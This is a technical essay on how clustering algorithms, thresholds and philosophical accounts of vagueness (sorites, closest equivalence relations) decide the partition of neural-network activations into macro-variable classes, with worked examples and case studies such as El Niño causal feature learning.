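The theorem covers every activation an experimenter could write into the network, but ordinary inputs produce far fewer. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) considers interventions that use only values the network computes on some input, and proves, under a stated assumption, that they are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. For a language model, this is because there are countably many prompts, which are finite sequences from a finite vocabulary, and each produces one activation at a given layer and position.

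A countable set of two or more points in activation space is never connected, so the chain theorem doesn't apply to the activations that real inputs reach. The relation can still fail to be transitive on them. The fractions between 0 and 1 are also countable, with a gap at every irrational number, but for any ε you can get from 0 to 1 in steps no larger than ε. A chain breaks only at a gap wider than ε in the effects. Two distant clusters of activations can therefore belong to one component if their effects overlap, as in the two-number network with clusters around (0, 0) and (100, −100).

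A gap of the right kind could arise where the network's output changes sharply. Let F(u, v) = 1/(1 + e^(−1000(u + v))), which is continuous and rises from near 0 to near 1 as u + v crosses zero. Whenever u + v is below −0.003 or above 0.003, the effect is within 0.05 of 0 or 1. In the full plane, a chain with ε = 0.10 can cross the narrow band between these values in several steps. If no real input produces an activation in the band, the remaining activations form two components, and the effects within each differ by at most 0.05. The relation is then transitive on these activations, and the macro-variable has two values.

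Whether trained networks leave such bands empty is an empirical question, and a finite sample can be misleading. If ε is smaller than the smallest gap between distinct effects in the sample, each effect forms its own component, even when the effects come from a continuous range. As the sample grows, gaps caused only by sampling tend to fill in, and a few activations in the right places are enough to join two groups into one component.

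## How the clustering algorithm and the threshold decide the partition

The relation "nearly the same effect" usually fails to sort activations into classes, so a researcher who wants classes has to use a clustering algorithm, which takes the distances between items and returns a partition. Ideally, all members of a class would have nearly the same effect, so no class would have a diameter above ε, and any two activations with nearly the same effect would share a class. No partition meets both requirements when the relation isn't transitive, so every algorithm violates at least one of them, and algorithms differ in where they do so.

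For example, the five activations a, b, c, d and e have effects 0.00, 0.08, 0.15, 0.24 and 0.33. At ε = 0.10, only neighbours have nearly the same effect, with gaps of 0.08, 0.07, 0.09 and 0.09.

### Five algorithms on the same activations

Single linkage starts with every activation in its own class and repeatedly merges the two closest classes, where the distance between two classes is the distance between their nearest members. Here it merges b and c at 0.07, adds a at 0.08, and adds d and e at 0.09, so all five activations are in one class before the distance reaches 0.10. Single linkage with threshold ε always returns the components described earlier, the sets of activations connected by chains. It never separates two activations with nearly the same effect, but it can also group activations that are far apart, which statisticians call chaining. In this example, a and e share a class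 although their effects differ by 0.33.

Complete linkage works the same way, except that the distance between two classes is the distance between their furthest members. It also merges b and c first. The class {b, c} is then 0.15 from a, measured to c, and 0.16 from d, so the next merge is d with e, at 0.09. Any further merge would create a class wider than 0.10, so the algorithm stops at {a}, {b, c} and {d, e}. All three classes are narrow enough, but a and b are in different classes, and so are c and d. The algorithm separates a from b, which are 0.08 apart, and keeps d with e, which are 0.09 apart, only because b had already merged with c.

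Hennig (2015), in *Clustering strategy and method selection*, treats single linkage and complete linkage as opposites, both too extreme for many applications. Single linkage serves only to keep different classes apart, and complete linkage only to keep the largest distance within a class small.

A faster method, often called the leader algorithm, goes through the activations once. The first activation becomes a leader. Each later one joins the first leader within ε of it or, if there is none, becomes a leader itself. In a left-to-right pass, a becomes a leader and b joins it. Next, c is 0.15 from a and becomes a leader, d joins c, and e is 0.18 from c and becomes a leader, which gives {a, b}, {c, d} and {e}. In a right-to-left pass, d joins e, b joins c, and a is left alone, which gives {a}, {b, c} and {d, e}. The two partitions have no class in common, although the data, the rule and the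 tolerance are the same.

The leader algorithm can also produce classes that are too wide. If it starts with c, both b and d join, and they are 0.16 apart. Each member is within ε of its leader, so when the effect distance is a metric, two members can differ by as much as 2ε.

Binning cuts the range of effects at fixed points, regardless of the distances between activations. Bins of width 0.10 starting at 0 give {a, b}, {c}, {d} and {e}. No class is too wide, but the bins split three of the four neighbouring pairs, including b and c, the closest pair. Starting the bins at −0.04 instead puts b and c together and separates a from b.

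The last method, k-means, has no tolerance. The user chooses the number of classes, k, and the algorithm tries to minimize the sum of the squared distances from each activation to the average of its class. For k = 2, the best partition is {a, b, c} and {d, e}, with a sum of about 0.0153. This partition breaks both requirements, since a and c are in the same class but 0.15 apart, while c and d are in different classes but only 0.09 apart.

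The usual procedure for k-means doesn't always find the best partition. It starts with k guesses for the averages, assigns each activation to the nearest, recalculates the averages, and repeats until nothing changes. If the guesses are the effects of d and e, it reaches {a, b, c} and {d, e}. If they are the effects of a and b, it stops at {a, b} and {c, d, e}, whose total is about 0.0194. It stops there because c, at 0.15, is slightly closer to the second group's average of 0.24 than to the first group's average of 0.04. Software typically starts from random guesses, so two runs on the same data can return different classes.

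| Method | Classes | Widest class | Neighbours in different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single linkage, ε = 0.10 | {a, b, c, d, e} | 0.33 | none |
| Complete linkage, ε = 0.10 | {a}, {b, c}, {d, e} | 0.09 | a–b, c–d |
| Leaders from the left, ε = 0.10 | {a, b}, {c, d}, {e} | 0.09 | b–c, d–e |
| Leaders from the right, ε = 0.10 | {a}, {b, c}, {d, e} | 0.09 | a–b, c–d |
| Bins of width 0.10 from 0 | {a, b}, {c}, {d}, {e} | 0.08 | b–c, c–d, d–e |
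| k-means, k = 2 | {a, b, c}, {d, e} | 0.15 | c–d |

No two activations share a class in every row. One could instead search for the partition that misplaces the fewest pairs, but that would be another method with its own criterion for a good partition.

In the earlier example of a transitive relation, with effects 0.00, 0.02, 0.04, 0.50 and 0.53, every method in the table puts the first three activations in one class and the last two in another. Binning is the only method that could still split one of these groups, if a bin edge fell inside it.

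Clustering algorithms often partition the same real data differently. Hennig describes a study by Jain and colleagues that ran 35 algorithms on 12 datasets and sorted the algorithms into five groups by how similar their partitions were. Hennig approves of this approach because methods with different aims can produce different but legitimate partitions of the same data.

### Changing the threshold, the data or the units

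Even with the algorithm fixed, a small change in ε can change the partition substantially. Single linkage gives three classes at ε = 0.08, {a, b, c}, {d} and {e}, but only one at ε = 0.09. This increase of 0.01 more than doubles the diameter of the widest class, from 0.15 to 0.33. No value of ε gives two classes, because the last two gaps are equal and single linkage merges across both at the same ε.

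Complete linkage looks steadier, returning {a}, {b, c} and {d, e} for every threshold from 0.09 up to, but not including, 0.15. This stability doesn't show that the activations form three groups, because throughout that range the algorithm separates c from d and joins d to e, even though the two gaps are the same size.

Complete linkage is also sensitive to small errors in the effects. Suppose we measure the effect of c again and get 0.17 instead of 0.15. Then c is closer to d than to b, so c and d merge first, followed by a and b. At ε = 0.10 the classes are {a, b}, {c, d} and {e}, all different from the original three. An effect averaged over a sample of prompts could easily shift by this much when the sample changes.

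Changing the units without changing ε can also change the partition. A logit difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. Some researchers use base-2 logarithms instead, which give the result in bits and make every number about 1.44 times as large. If the five effects are logit differences, converting them to bits increases the smallest gap from 0.07 to about 0.101. Every gap then exceeds the ε of 0.10, so single linkage returns five classes instead of one.

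Converting ε along with the effects fixes this problem, but no conversion of ε can undo a change that stretches some parts of the scale more than others, such as a switch from logit differences to probabilities. Hennig gives an example from research on social classes that used the logarithms of people's savings. Since zero has no logarithm, the researchers first had to add a constant to every amount. Adding $1 leaves a wide gap between people with no savings and people with a few hundred dollars, and many algorithms then put those with no savings in a separate cluster. The researchers added $50 because they did not think having no savings was very different from having a little.

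### El Niño with two to sixteen states

Researchers in causal feature learning build macro-variables from real data by estimating the effect of each detailed state and clustering the estimates. In the El Niño study, Chalupka and colleagues used 13,140 pairs of maps to build one macro-variable for winds over the equatorial Pacific and another for sea temperature. Each pair had one wind map and one temperature map, both weekly averages from 1979 to 2014. In theory, the wind states are classes of effect-equivalent maps, and two temperature maps are equivalent if every wind map makes them equally probable. The algorithm approximates these classes in four steps.

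1. Train a neural network to predict the temperature map from the wind map. Because training minimises the squared error, the prediction approximates the average temperature map for those winds.
2. Cluster the predictions. Wind maps whose predictions fall in the same cluster form one state of the wind macro-variable.
3. Take each temperature map and each wind state in turn, and measure how far the map is from its near neighbours among the temperature maps that occurred with that wind state. A short distance means that such maps are common when the winds are in that state.
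4. Each temperature map now has a list of distances, one for each wind state. Cluster the temperature maps by these lists.

The first step departs from the definition, since two wind maps can lead to the same average temperatures but different temperature probabilities. Chalupka and colleagues accept this risk because estimating full probability distributions over such large maps is very hard. They also emphasise that nobody set the winds experimentally, so their classes reflect how well winds predict temperatures and may not be causal. A researcher who studies a neural network can avoid both problems by patching in each activation and recording what happens, but must still choose a clustering algorithm and the number of classes to group the recorded effects.

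Chalupka and colleagues call their choice of four states "rather arbitrary". In the temperature state they identified as El Niño, about 75% of the maps were more than 0.5°C above normal in the part of the Pacific that climate scientists use to define the phenomenon. In the La Niña state, about 85% were more than 0.5°C below normal. To test how much the choice of four mattered, they repeated the analysis with every number of states from 2 to 16 and recorded the precision each time. For El Niño, the precision is the largest share of unusually warm maps in any single state. With two or three states, neither phenomenon stood out. With more than four, the precision was high and rose slowly as the number increased.

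This is good evidence that El Niño is not a by-product of asking for exactly four states, but weaker evidence about which maps belong to El Niño. As the number of states grew, each of the most precise El Niño states was a strict subset of the one before, so maps that counted as El Niño in a coarse analysis dropped out in a finer one. Losing these maps doesn't lower the highest precision. The share of warm maps in a state is an average of the shares in its parts, so when the state splits, at least one part has a share as high as before. A state that contained a single very warm map would have a precision of 100%. Repeated splitting would therefore produce the slow rise in precision anyway, so the rise is no reason to prefer sixteen states to four.

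The choice of what to cluster mattered more. Chalupka and colleagues also applied k-means directly to the temperature maps, ignoring the winds, with between 4 and 16 clusters. This approach never exceeded the precision of causal feature learning. Direct clustering grouped the maps by appearance, while causal feature learning grouped them by their relation to the winds.

A final check by Chalupka and colleagues shows the threshold problem. They shuffled the maps in time, so that the winds no longer carried any information about the temperatures, and again set the algorithm to find four states of each variable. There should then be only one wind state. The algorithm returned four, but the probabilities of the four temperature states were nearly the same for all of them. For the third temperature state, for example, they were 0.25, 0.25, 0.26 and 0.24. Chalupka and colleagues count these as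 equal and conclude that there is really just one wind state.

They then consider whether to merge the third and fourth temperature states, whose probabilities are around 0.25 and 0.27. They write that there are three or four temperature states, depending on whether these numbers are close enough. But they ignored a difference of the same size, 0.02, when they counted wind states. Their definition requires exact equality, so it doesn't help with either decision.

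Getting the same classes on every run also does not show that there are separate groups. Hennig gives the example of points spread evenly over a rectangle twice as long as it is wide. With k = 2, k-means cuts the rectangle into the same two halves almost every time, with only a few points near the cut changing sides, even though there is no gap between the halves. Arias-Castro and Coda (2024) similarly object in *An Axiomatic Definition of Hierarchical Clustering* that k-means can divide a connected region of uniform density.

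### Job training, newspapers and redlining

*Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* applies a similar method to three datasets. A neural network estimates how the outcome depends on a person's characteristics, and k-means groups people by these estimates. The researchers prefer k-means to DBSCAN, another common algorithm that determines the number of classes automatically, because k-means lets them set that number.

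DBSCAN needs two other settings, a radius and a minimum count. An activation is a core point if at least the minimum number of activations, counting itself, are within the radius. Core points within the radius of one another share a class, and any other activation within the radius of a core point joins that point's class. The remaining activations are noise. With a radius of 0.10, a minimum of three puts all five activations in one class, while a minimum of four makes them all noise. Hennig remarks that choosing the resolution for methods of this type is often no easier than choosing the number of classes.

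The first dataset comes from the National Supported Work programme, an American experiment in job training. The outcome is the change in a person's income, and the characteristics include age, education and whether the person received the training. With two classes, one consisted mostly of younger, trained people and the other of older, untrained people. With three or four classes, education also mattered. A class of mainly untrained people persisted throughout, while the other classes split further.

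That class, made up entirely of untrained people, depended on how the researchers recorded the outcome. In an appendix, they sorted the income changes into bins with equal numbers of people and ran the algorithm again. With ten bins, the result for two classes was almost the same as before, but with four classes, every class included trained people. The researchers then tried larger numbers of bins, up to 435. Of the 13 numbers they list, only 218 and 435 brought the class back. For the other 11, including 262, 305, 348 and 392, trained people made up at least 10% of every class.

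The researchers conclude that the class becomes more likely to appear as the number of bins grows, and note that their algorithm has a random element. But they list only one result for each number of bins, and the class appears in only two of the 13, which is too few to tell a trend from luck. Either way, it is harder to treat the class as a real feature of the programme, because its existence depends on the number of bins, the random start, or both.

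The second dataset covers 3,347 people in an experiment on newspapers and political opinion. Some received a free subscription to the *Washington Post*, some to the more conservative *Washington Times*, and some to neither. The researchers grouped people into classes by characteristics such as age, sex and voting history. They then used the classes, in place of the original characteristics, to estimate each newspaper's effect on an index of political views, where higher numbers are more conservative. They did this with 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12 classes.

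| Number of classes | Effect of the *Post* | Effect of the *Times* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.073 | 0.011 |
| 4 | −0.074 | 0.001 |
| 6 | −0.068 | −0.002 |
| 8 | −0.068 | 0.009 |
| 12 | −0.065 | 0.002 |

The estimates for the *Post* hardly change. Those for the *Times* are close to zero and change sign when there are six classes. The standard errors are all about 0.047, so none of the ten estimates is clearly different from zero. The researchers conclude that each newspaper moved its readers towards its own politics, but the estimates for the *Times* don't support this.

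The steady estimates for the *Post* are weak evidence that the classes are good. People were assigned newspapers at random, so on average the groups were alike in age, sex and everything else. Any reasonable way of grouping people by those characteristics would therefore give about the same estimate, even if the classes were completely different.

The third dataset compares 487 American census tracts whose redlining score rose between 2010 and 2020 with similar tracts whose score did not. Redlining is the practice of marking whole neighbourhoods as bad risks for mortgages. The classes differed in the tracts' other characteristics, but each contained a similar mix of the two kinds of tract. This supports the comparison between the tracts but doesn't test how the classes depend on the settings.

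Other researchers who cluster estimated effects face the same choice. In one application, *Causal K-Means Clustering* (2024) groups people by their estimated average outcomes under three treatments, and uses six clusters based on how much each extra cluster improved the fit. The paper acknowledges that this is a rule of thumb and that how to choose the number in a principled way is still an open problem. Hennig doubts that the data alone could ever determine the number. In Hennig's view, each of the many supposedly objective criteria for the best number of clusters amounts to a definition of "best", and the user still has to decide which definition suits the purpose.

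### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

*An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (Kleinberg, 2002) limits how far a better algorithm could remove the need for these choices. It considers functions that take only the distances between a finite number of items and return a partition, and proves that no such function can satisfy all of three conditions that each seem reasonable.

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying all the distances by the same positive number doesn't change the partition.
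- **Richness:** every possible partition is the result for some set of distances.
- **Consistency:** the partition stays the same if distances within classes shrink or stay the same and distances between classes grow or stay the same.

No function satisfies all three when there are at least two items. A short argument shows why they clash.

1. By richness, there are distances d₁ for which the function puts every item in its own class, and distances d₂ for which it puts all the items in one class.
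2. Multiply d₁ by a number so small that every distance falls below the corresponding distance in d₂. By scale invariance, every item is still in its own class.
3. One can also reach these small distances by starting from d₂ and only shrinking. Under d₂ all the distances are within a single class, so by consistency all the items must still be in one class. This contradicts the second step.

The argument covers effects that are single numbers, because points on a line stay on a line when all the distances shrink in proportion.

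As Hennig reports, Kleinberg showed that single linkage can satisfy any two of the three conditions, depending on when it stops merging. Stopping at a fixed distance, such as ε = 0.10, violates scale invariance, as the change from natural logarithms to bits showed. Stopping at a fixed number of classes violates richness, because it rules out partitions with any other number of classes. Stopping at a fixed fraction of the largest distance violates consistency.

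The five activations illustrate the last case. Suppose single linkage stops at 0.3 times the largest distance, which is 0.33. The threshold is then 0.099, and all five activations are in one class. Now suppose the effects of a, b and c move to 0.148, 0.149 and 0.150, and those of d and e to 0.240 and 0.241. No distance has grown, so consistency requires all five to stay in one class. But the largest distance is now 0.093 and the threshold is about 0.028, so the algorithm returns {a, b, c} and {d, e}.

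Most people would say the algorithm is right here and the consistency condition is wrong, since the activations now form two tight groups. Hennig makes this objection, as do Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*. They show that a method can satisfy all three conditions if it returns a hierarchy of nested classes instead of one partition. According to Arias-Castro and Coda, Kleinberg also recognised the problem and proposed a weaker condition that allows classes to split or merge. Some methods satisfy this weaker condition together with scale invariance and richness.

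Scale invariance is often the easiest condition to give up for activations. Effects have units, and a researcher may have a reason to ignore logit differences below 0.10 regardless of the other distances in the sample. Kleinberg's theorem is therefore not an objection to clustering with a fixed ε. But none of the three conditions limits the diameter of a class, so a method can satisfy two of them, the most the theorem allows, and still put a and e in the same class.

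### Fixing the number of classes

Zadeh and Ben-David (2009), in *A Uniqueness Theorem for Clustering*, avoid the contradiction by making the number of classes, k, part of the input, as k-means does. They replace richness with k-richness, which requires only that every partition into k classes be possible. Scale invariance and consistency now apply separately for each k but are otherwise unchanged.

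The three conditions are compatible when the function must return exactly k classes. The argument for Kleinberg's theorem compares a partition into single items with a partition into one class, and such a function can't return both. More generally, the conditions conflict when the function can return two different partitions, one of which subdivides the other. This can't happen when both partitions have the same number of classes.

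Several methods meet these conditions, so the conditions still don't determine the classes. Two examples are single linkage stopped at k classes and min-sum clustering, which minimizes the sum of all distances within classes. For k = 2, min-sum clustering divides the five activations into {a, b, c} and {d, e}, with a sum of 0.39.

Single linkage doesn't determine a unique partition for k = 2. After it merges a, b and c, the distances from c to d and from d to e are both 0.09. Merging d with the larger class gives {a, b, c, d} and {e}, while merging d with e gives {a, b, c} and {d, e}, the same partition as min-sum clustering. Zadeh and Ben-David allow an arbitrary rule for ties. Kuroda and colleagues prove that if a method always merges exactly two classes at a time, its result can depend on how the items are labelled, such as by their row order in a data file. They prefer a version that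 carries out all tied merges at once, but here it goes from three classes directly to one, so it gives no partition for k = 2.

To single out one method, Zadeh and Ben-David add two conditions. Order-consistency requires the classes to depend only on the ranking of the distances, so replacing the distances with other numbers in the same order doesn't change the classes. This implies scale invariance. MST-coherence requires two sets of distances with the same minimum spanning tree to give the same classes. The minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. For the five activations, it consists of the four links between neighbours. They prove that single linkage is the only method that satisfies consistency, k-richness, order-consistency and MST-coherence.

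Their proof shows that any method meeting the four conditions must agree with single linkage. Suppose single linkage returns a partition P for some distances d. By k-richness, the other method also returns P for some distances, though perhaps not for d. The proof changes those distances into d step by step without changing the other method's output. Consistency allows distances within the classes of P to shrink and distances between them to grow. Some distances within a class must end up longer than some distances between classes, and MST-coherence allows this because a chain of shorter links already connects the points within the class. Order-consistency allows the final adjustment of the distances to match d.

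MST-coherence amounts to assuming that chains are what matters. Suppose each effect consists of two numbers, so that the effects are points in a plane. The five activations could lie on a straight line, with a and e 0.33 apart, or on a ring, with the same four distances between neighbours but only 0.12 between a and e. Both arrangements have the same minimum spanning tree, so a method that satisfies MST-coherence has to return the same classes for both, even though the diameter of the whole set is far larger on the line.

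Single linkage does well under other sets of conditions too. Hennig describes two sets from 1971. Only single linkage satisfied one of them, and it met eight of the nine criteria in the other, more than any other method compared. Because single linkage is also known for chaining and very wide classes, Hennig takes such results as a reason to question the conditions rather than to reject the other methods.

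Zadeh and Ben-David recommend single linkage for cases where a chain of small steps is meaningful, and don't claim that every clustering method should satisfy MST-coherence. One such case is folk tales that people have copied repeatedly with small changes. The first and last versions may have little in common, but the versions in between show that they share an origin. By contrast, the activations between a and e don't show that a and e have similar effects. Patching in e instead of a changes the output by 0.33, however many activations lie between them.

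## The sorites paradox and the closest equivalence relation

Any partition of the five activations into two or more classes separates at least one pair of neighbours with nearly the same effect. If b and c are such a pair, it can seem mistaken to put them in different classes. Philosophers have long raised the same problem about heaps and bald men, and some have worked out how to replace a non-transitive relation with the closest equivalence relation.

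### From one grain to a heap

The sorites paradox takes its name from the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one. Repeating this step leads to the false conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, the argument works for any word that has a series of cases in which neighbours differ only slightly and the word applies to the first case but not the last. Philosophers call a word "tolerant" if such a small difference can never affect whether it applies. Tolerance in this sense is a property of words and has no numerical value, unlike the tolerance ε.

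A similar argument applies to activations. Let K be a class that contains a but not e, with ε = 0.10.

1. The activation a is in K.
2. If x is in K and y has nearly the same effect as x, then y is in K.
3. Each of a, b, c and d has nearly the same effect as the next activation in the series.
4. Therefore e is in K.

The effects rise from 0.00 to 0.33 in steps of less than 0.10, which is not paradoxical in itself. The contradiction arises only because the second line makes membership of K tolerant.

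Every partition that puts the two ends of a chain in different classes breaks this rule. Starting from the end in K, the chain reaches a first activation outside K. The activation just before it is in K, and the two have nearly the same effect. If F is continuous, a chain connects any two activations in the full space, so every partition of that space into two or more classes breaks the rule.

For heaps, the corresponding conclusion is that some single grain makes the difference, which most people find hard to believe. Graff (1997), in *The Phenomena of Vagueness*, argues that a solution to the paradox must therefore do more than reject the tolerance rule. It must also explain why nobody can find the step where the rule fails, and why the rule is so attractive.

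Both questions are easier for activations. Anyone can find the failures by comparing the partition with the table of effect distances. The rule is attractive because it is true of exact effect equivalence. If x is in a class and y has exactly the same effect, then y is in that class too. The rule is false if y only needs to have nearly the same effect.

### What the answers to the paradox would mean for activations

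Philosophers devised their answers for words like "heap" and "bald", so applying them to classes of activations is only an analogy.

Timothy Williamson and others hold that vague words have sharp boundaries in unknown places. On this view, called epistemicism, some particular grain turns a non-heap into a heap, so one step of the argument is false. Williamson explains our ignorance of the boundary by arguing that knowledge needs a margin for error. If we call a borderline colour blue when a barely different shade isn't blue, we are right only by luck. Epistemicism's main advantage is that it requires no change to ordinary logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that its main difficulty is saying what fixes the boundary. Williamson answers that the way people use the word does, but nobody can state how.

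For activations, epistemicism would mean that one partition is correct and the clustering algorithms are attempts to find it. This is plausible if something outside the clustering fixes the classes, such as a wide gap in the effects that the sample is too small to reveal. But if the effects form a continuous range, a researcher can know F, ε and every distance and still have no reason to prefer one boundary over another. Existing usage of the name "K" doesn't fix the boundary either, because the researcher has only just introduced the name.

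Supervaluationists, such as Kit Fine and Rosanna Keefe, hold that our use of a vague word leaves its boundary undecided. They consider all the admissible ways of making the word precise and count a sentence as true if it is true on all of them. "Some grain makes the difference" is then true, because every precise version has a boundary, but "this grain makes the difference" is not true of any particular grain. Critics find it odd that the general claim can be true without a true instance. Williamson also objects that some standard forms of reasoning, including proof by contradiction, fail once the language contains a word for "definitely".

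Suppose a researcher admits the four partitions that cut the series from a to e exactly once. In all four, a and e are in different classes and some pair of neighbours is separated. But each pair of neighbours is separated in only one of the four, so no boundary is definite. Reporting only what holds in every admissible partition is a cautious policy that works for activations as well as for words, but it depends on which partitions count as admissible and may leave little to report.

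Joseph Goguen, Lotfi Zadeh and others replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. In the example, membership of K could fall in proportion to the effect, from 1 for a to about 0.76 for b, 0.55 for c, 0.27 for d and 0 for e. In a standard logic of this kind, the degree of truth of "if x is in K, then y is in K" falls short of 1 by the drop in membership from x to y. Each step is then true to a degree of at least 0.72, but the small losses add up, much as small differences in effect do, and the conclusion has degree 0.

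Degrees of membership describe gradual change well, but the numbers need justification, since a straight-line fall from a to e is only one of many possibilities. The degrees also don't give each activation a single class, which a macro-variable needs. Using just three values, "in", "borderline" and "out", doesn't help, because it creates two sharp boundaries instead of one. If a and b are in K, c is borderline, and d and e are out, the boundaries separate b from c and c from d.

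Contextualists hold that the boundary moves as people consider different cases. On Graff's version, if two things are relevantly similar in the context, a vague word applies to both or neither. The boundary is then never between the two cases someone is comparing, which explains why the tolerance rule seems true at each step. A common objection is that the paradox concerns a series of heights or colours, and doesn't depend on anyone judging the cases in order.

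Contextualism may explain why the tolerance rule appeals to researchers, since a patching experiment often compares two activations at a time. It is less useful for defining classes, because a macro-variable has to keep the same values throughout an analysis. If every pair of neighbours counts as the same class whenever someone compares them, the result is the tolerance relation again, which is not a partition.

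Diana Raffman's later theory fits clustering better. It holds that a vague word has many permissible stopping places, all arbitrary. One speaker may stop calling people old at 67 and another at 65, and neither is wrong. Critics object that this makes truth depend on a choice even when the speaker, the purpose and the rest of the context are fixed. That may be a serious problem for a theory of words, but for activations it only means that a claim such as "b and c have the same macro-variable value" is incomplete until the researcher names the partition.

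Michael Dummett drew the more radical conclusion that words for observable qualities are incoherent when their use is supposed to follow a non-transitive relation of looking the same. An analogous conclusion is correct for partitions, because no partition can have several classes, obey the tolerance rule and cover activations that are all connected by chains. A researcher has to give up one of these requirements.

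### Does "looks the same" fail to be transitive?

Dummett's argument assumes that perceptual indiscriminability is non-transitive, as Poincaré's weights seem to show. Raffman has questioned this assumption. One reason to doubt it is that how something looks can depend on what is beside it. Suppose someone sees a colour patch with its left neighbour and the two match, then sees it with its right neighbour and those two match. This shows a failure of transitivity only if the middle patch looked the same both times.

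Graff also rejects the assumption, but on different grounds. A paradox about appearances needs a series in which each thing looks the same as its neighbour but different from more distant members. Graff argues that continuous change in appearance doesn't provide such a series, because either appearances do not change continuously or people have unlimited powers of discrimination, in which case neighbours do not look the same.

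These doubts don't apply to computed effect distances. For a fixed network, prompt and effect F, F(b) has the same value whether the researcher compares b with a or with c. The failure of transitivity among a, b and c therefore doesn't depend on how anything looks. Being able to detect every difference wouldn't remove it either, because the researcher chooses to ignore small ones.

### Criteria of identity

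Williamson also studied what to do when a non-transitive relation is supposed to settle whether two things are the same. A criterion of identity has the form

f(x) = f(y) if and only if R(x, y).

For perceived colours, x and y might be colour samples, f(x) the colour that someone perceives in x, and R the relation of looking the same. For a macro-variable, f(x) is its value at the activation x, and R is "nearly the same effect". Identity is transitive, so if R isn't, no function f can satisfy the criterion. Williamson proposed replacing R with an equivalence relation as close to it as possible. In *Closer*, De Clercq and Horsten (2005) describe the two ways of doing this that Williamson considered.

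The approach from above uses the transitive closure of R, the smallest equivalence relation that includes every pair R relates. It suits cases where R is clearly sufficient for identity, as some people think certain kinds of mental continuity are sufficient for being the same person. There is always exactly one such relation, but De Clercq and Horsten object that using it means accepting the sorites argument. Applied to colours, it would make orange the same as yellow and leave only one colour.

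The approach from below takes a maximal relation, which is an equivalence relation that joins only pairs related by R and cannot be enlarged without joining an unrelated pair. It suits cases where R is clearly necessary for identity, as looking the same is necessary for being the same perceived colour. A researcher who allows no class to be wider than ε treats having nearly the same effect as necessary for sharing a value, and so works from below. A researcher who never separates a pair with nearly the same effect treats it as sufficient, and so works from above.

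The five activations have three maximal relations, with these classes:

- {a, b}, {c, d} and {e}
- {a, b}, {c} and {d, e}
- {a}, {b, c} and {d, e}

*On best transitive approximations to simple graphs* (Delvaux and Horsten, 2004) gives a fast way to find a maximal relation. The procedure takes the items in any order and adds each to an existing class if it is related to every member of that class. Otherwise, the item starts a new class. Unlike the leader algorithm, this procedure never produces a class wider than ε. It can produce any maximal relation, depending on the order of the items.

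Williamson suggested that it may sometimes be reasonable to prefer the maximal relations with the fewest classes. This doesn't help here, because all three maximal relations have three classes. This preference also makes the problem much harder in general. Delvaux and Horsten show that finding a maximal relation with the fewest classes is equivalent to colouring the points of a network with as few colours as possible so that no two linked points share a colour. No fast general method is known for doing this.

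### Counting mistakes

De Clercq and Horsten point out that R might be neither necessary nor sufficient for identity. They allow the new equivalence relation to join some pairs that R does not relate and separate some that it does, and they count each such pair as one mistake. The closest equivalence relation is the one with the fewest mistakes. They call this the overlapping approach because R and the new relation overlap without either containing the other, although the equivalence classes do not overlap.

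Their example has five objects. Objects 3 and 4 are related, objects 1 and 2 are each related to both 3 and 4 but not to each other, and object 5 is related only to 4. The approach from above puts all five in one class and joins four unrelated pairs. The approach from below can at best keep three mutually related objects together, such as 2, 3 and 4, which separates three related pairs. Putting the first four in one class and leaving object 5 alone makes only two mistakes, joining 1 with 2 and separating 4 from 5. With larger groups, the advantage can be arbitrarily large.

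For the activations a to e, the smallest possible number of mistakes is also two. If each activation has its own class, there are four mistakes, one for each pair of neighbours. Putting several activations in one class removes a mistake for every related pair in it and adds one for every unrelated pair. A class of two neighbours saves one mistake. So does a class of three in a row, which contains two related pairs and one unrelated pair. Four in a row save nothing, all five together make things worse, and classes that skip an activation never save anything. Five activations have room for at most two classes with more than one member, so the most anyone can save is two, leaving two mistakes. Five partitions achieve this:

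| Partition | Related pairs it separates | Unrelated pairs it joins | Widest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b}, {c, d}, {e} | b–c, d–e | none | 0.09 |
| {a, b}, {c}, {d, e} | b–c, c–d | none | 0.09 |
| {a}, {b, c}, {d, e} | a–b, c–d | none | 0.09 |
| {a, b, c}, {d, e} | c–d | a–c | 0.15 |
| {a, b}, {c, d, e} | b–c | c–e | 0.18 |

This agrees with a theorem of Delvaux and Horsten. If no three items are all related to one another, the minimum number of mistakes is the number of related pairs minus the largest number of related pairs that can be chosen so that no two share an item. Here that is 4 − 2 = 2.

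So "the closest equivalence relation" need not refer to just one relation. Choosing the fewest classes would narrow the five partitions to the last two, but those are the two with a class wider than ε. De Clercq and Horsten discuss two views of such ties, both from Williamson. On the ignorance view, one of the closest relations is correct, although we may never know which. On the supervaluation view, two things definitely share a class if every closest relation joins them, and definitely do not if every closest relation separates them. All five partitions separate a and b from d and e, which settles four of the ten pairs. They disagree about the other six, so no two items definitely share a class on this view.

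De Clercq and Horsten also suggest breaking ties by giving each pair a weight w between 0 and 1 for how confident we are that it is related. Separating the pair then adds a penalty of w, and joining it adds 1 − w. For the activations, the weight could fall steadily from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 2ε. The partition {a}, {b, c}, {d, e} then has the lowest total penalty, 2.5, just ahead of three others at 2.6. But if a second measurement puts the effect of c at 0.17 instead of 0.15, the best partition becomes {a, b}, {c, d}, {e}, which has no class in common with the first. If we counted mistakes without weights, the same five partitions would still tie, because all the related pairs are still related. The weights break the tie using differences that may only be measurement error.

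In *On the Logical Adequacy of Identity Criteria*, Carrara and Gaio propose fixing the context (the set of objects under consideration) and the granular level (how finely one distinguishes them) before looking for the closest equivalence relation. Two colour samples that look the same may look different when viewed close up or compared with further samples. In an activation space, the context corresponds to the sample of activations and the granular level to ε.

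Stating both is good practice because either can change the result. If the sample contains only a, b and c, for example, the minimum is one mistake, and one way to reach it is to put all three in one class. But stating both doesn't remove the ties. At ε = 0.20, the minimum for the five activations is three mistakes, and five partitions again reach it, including the one with a single class.

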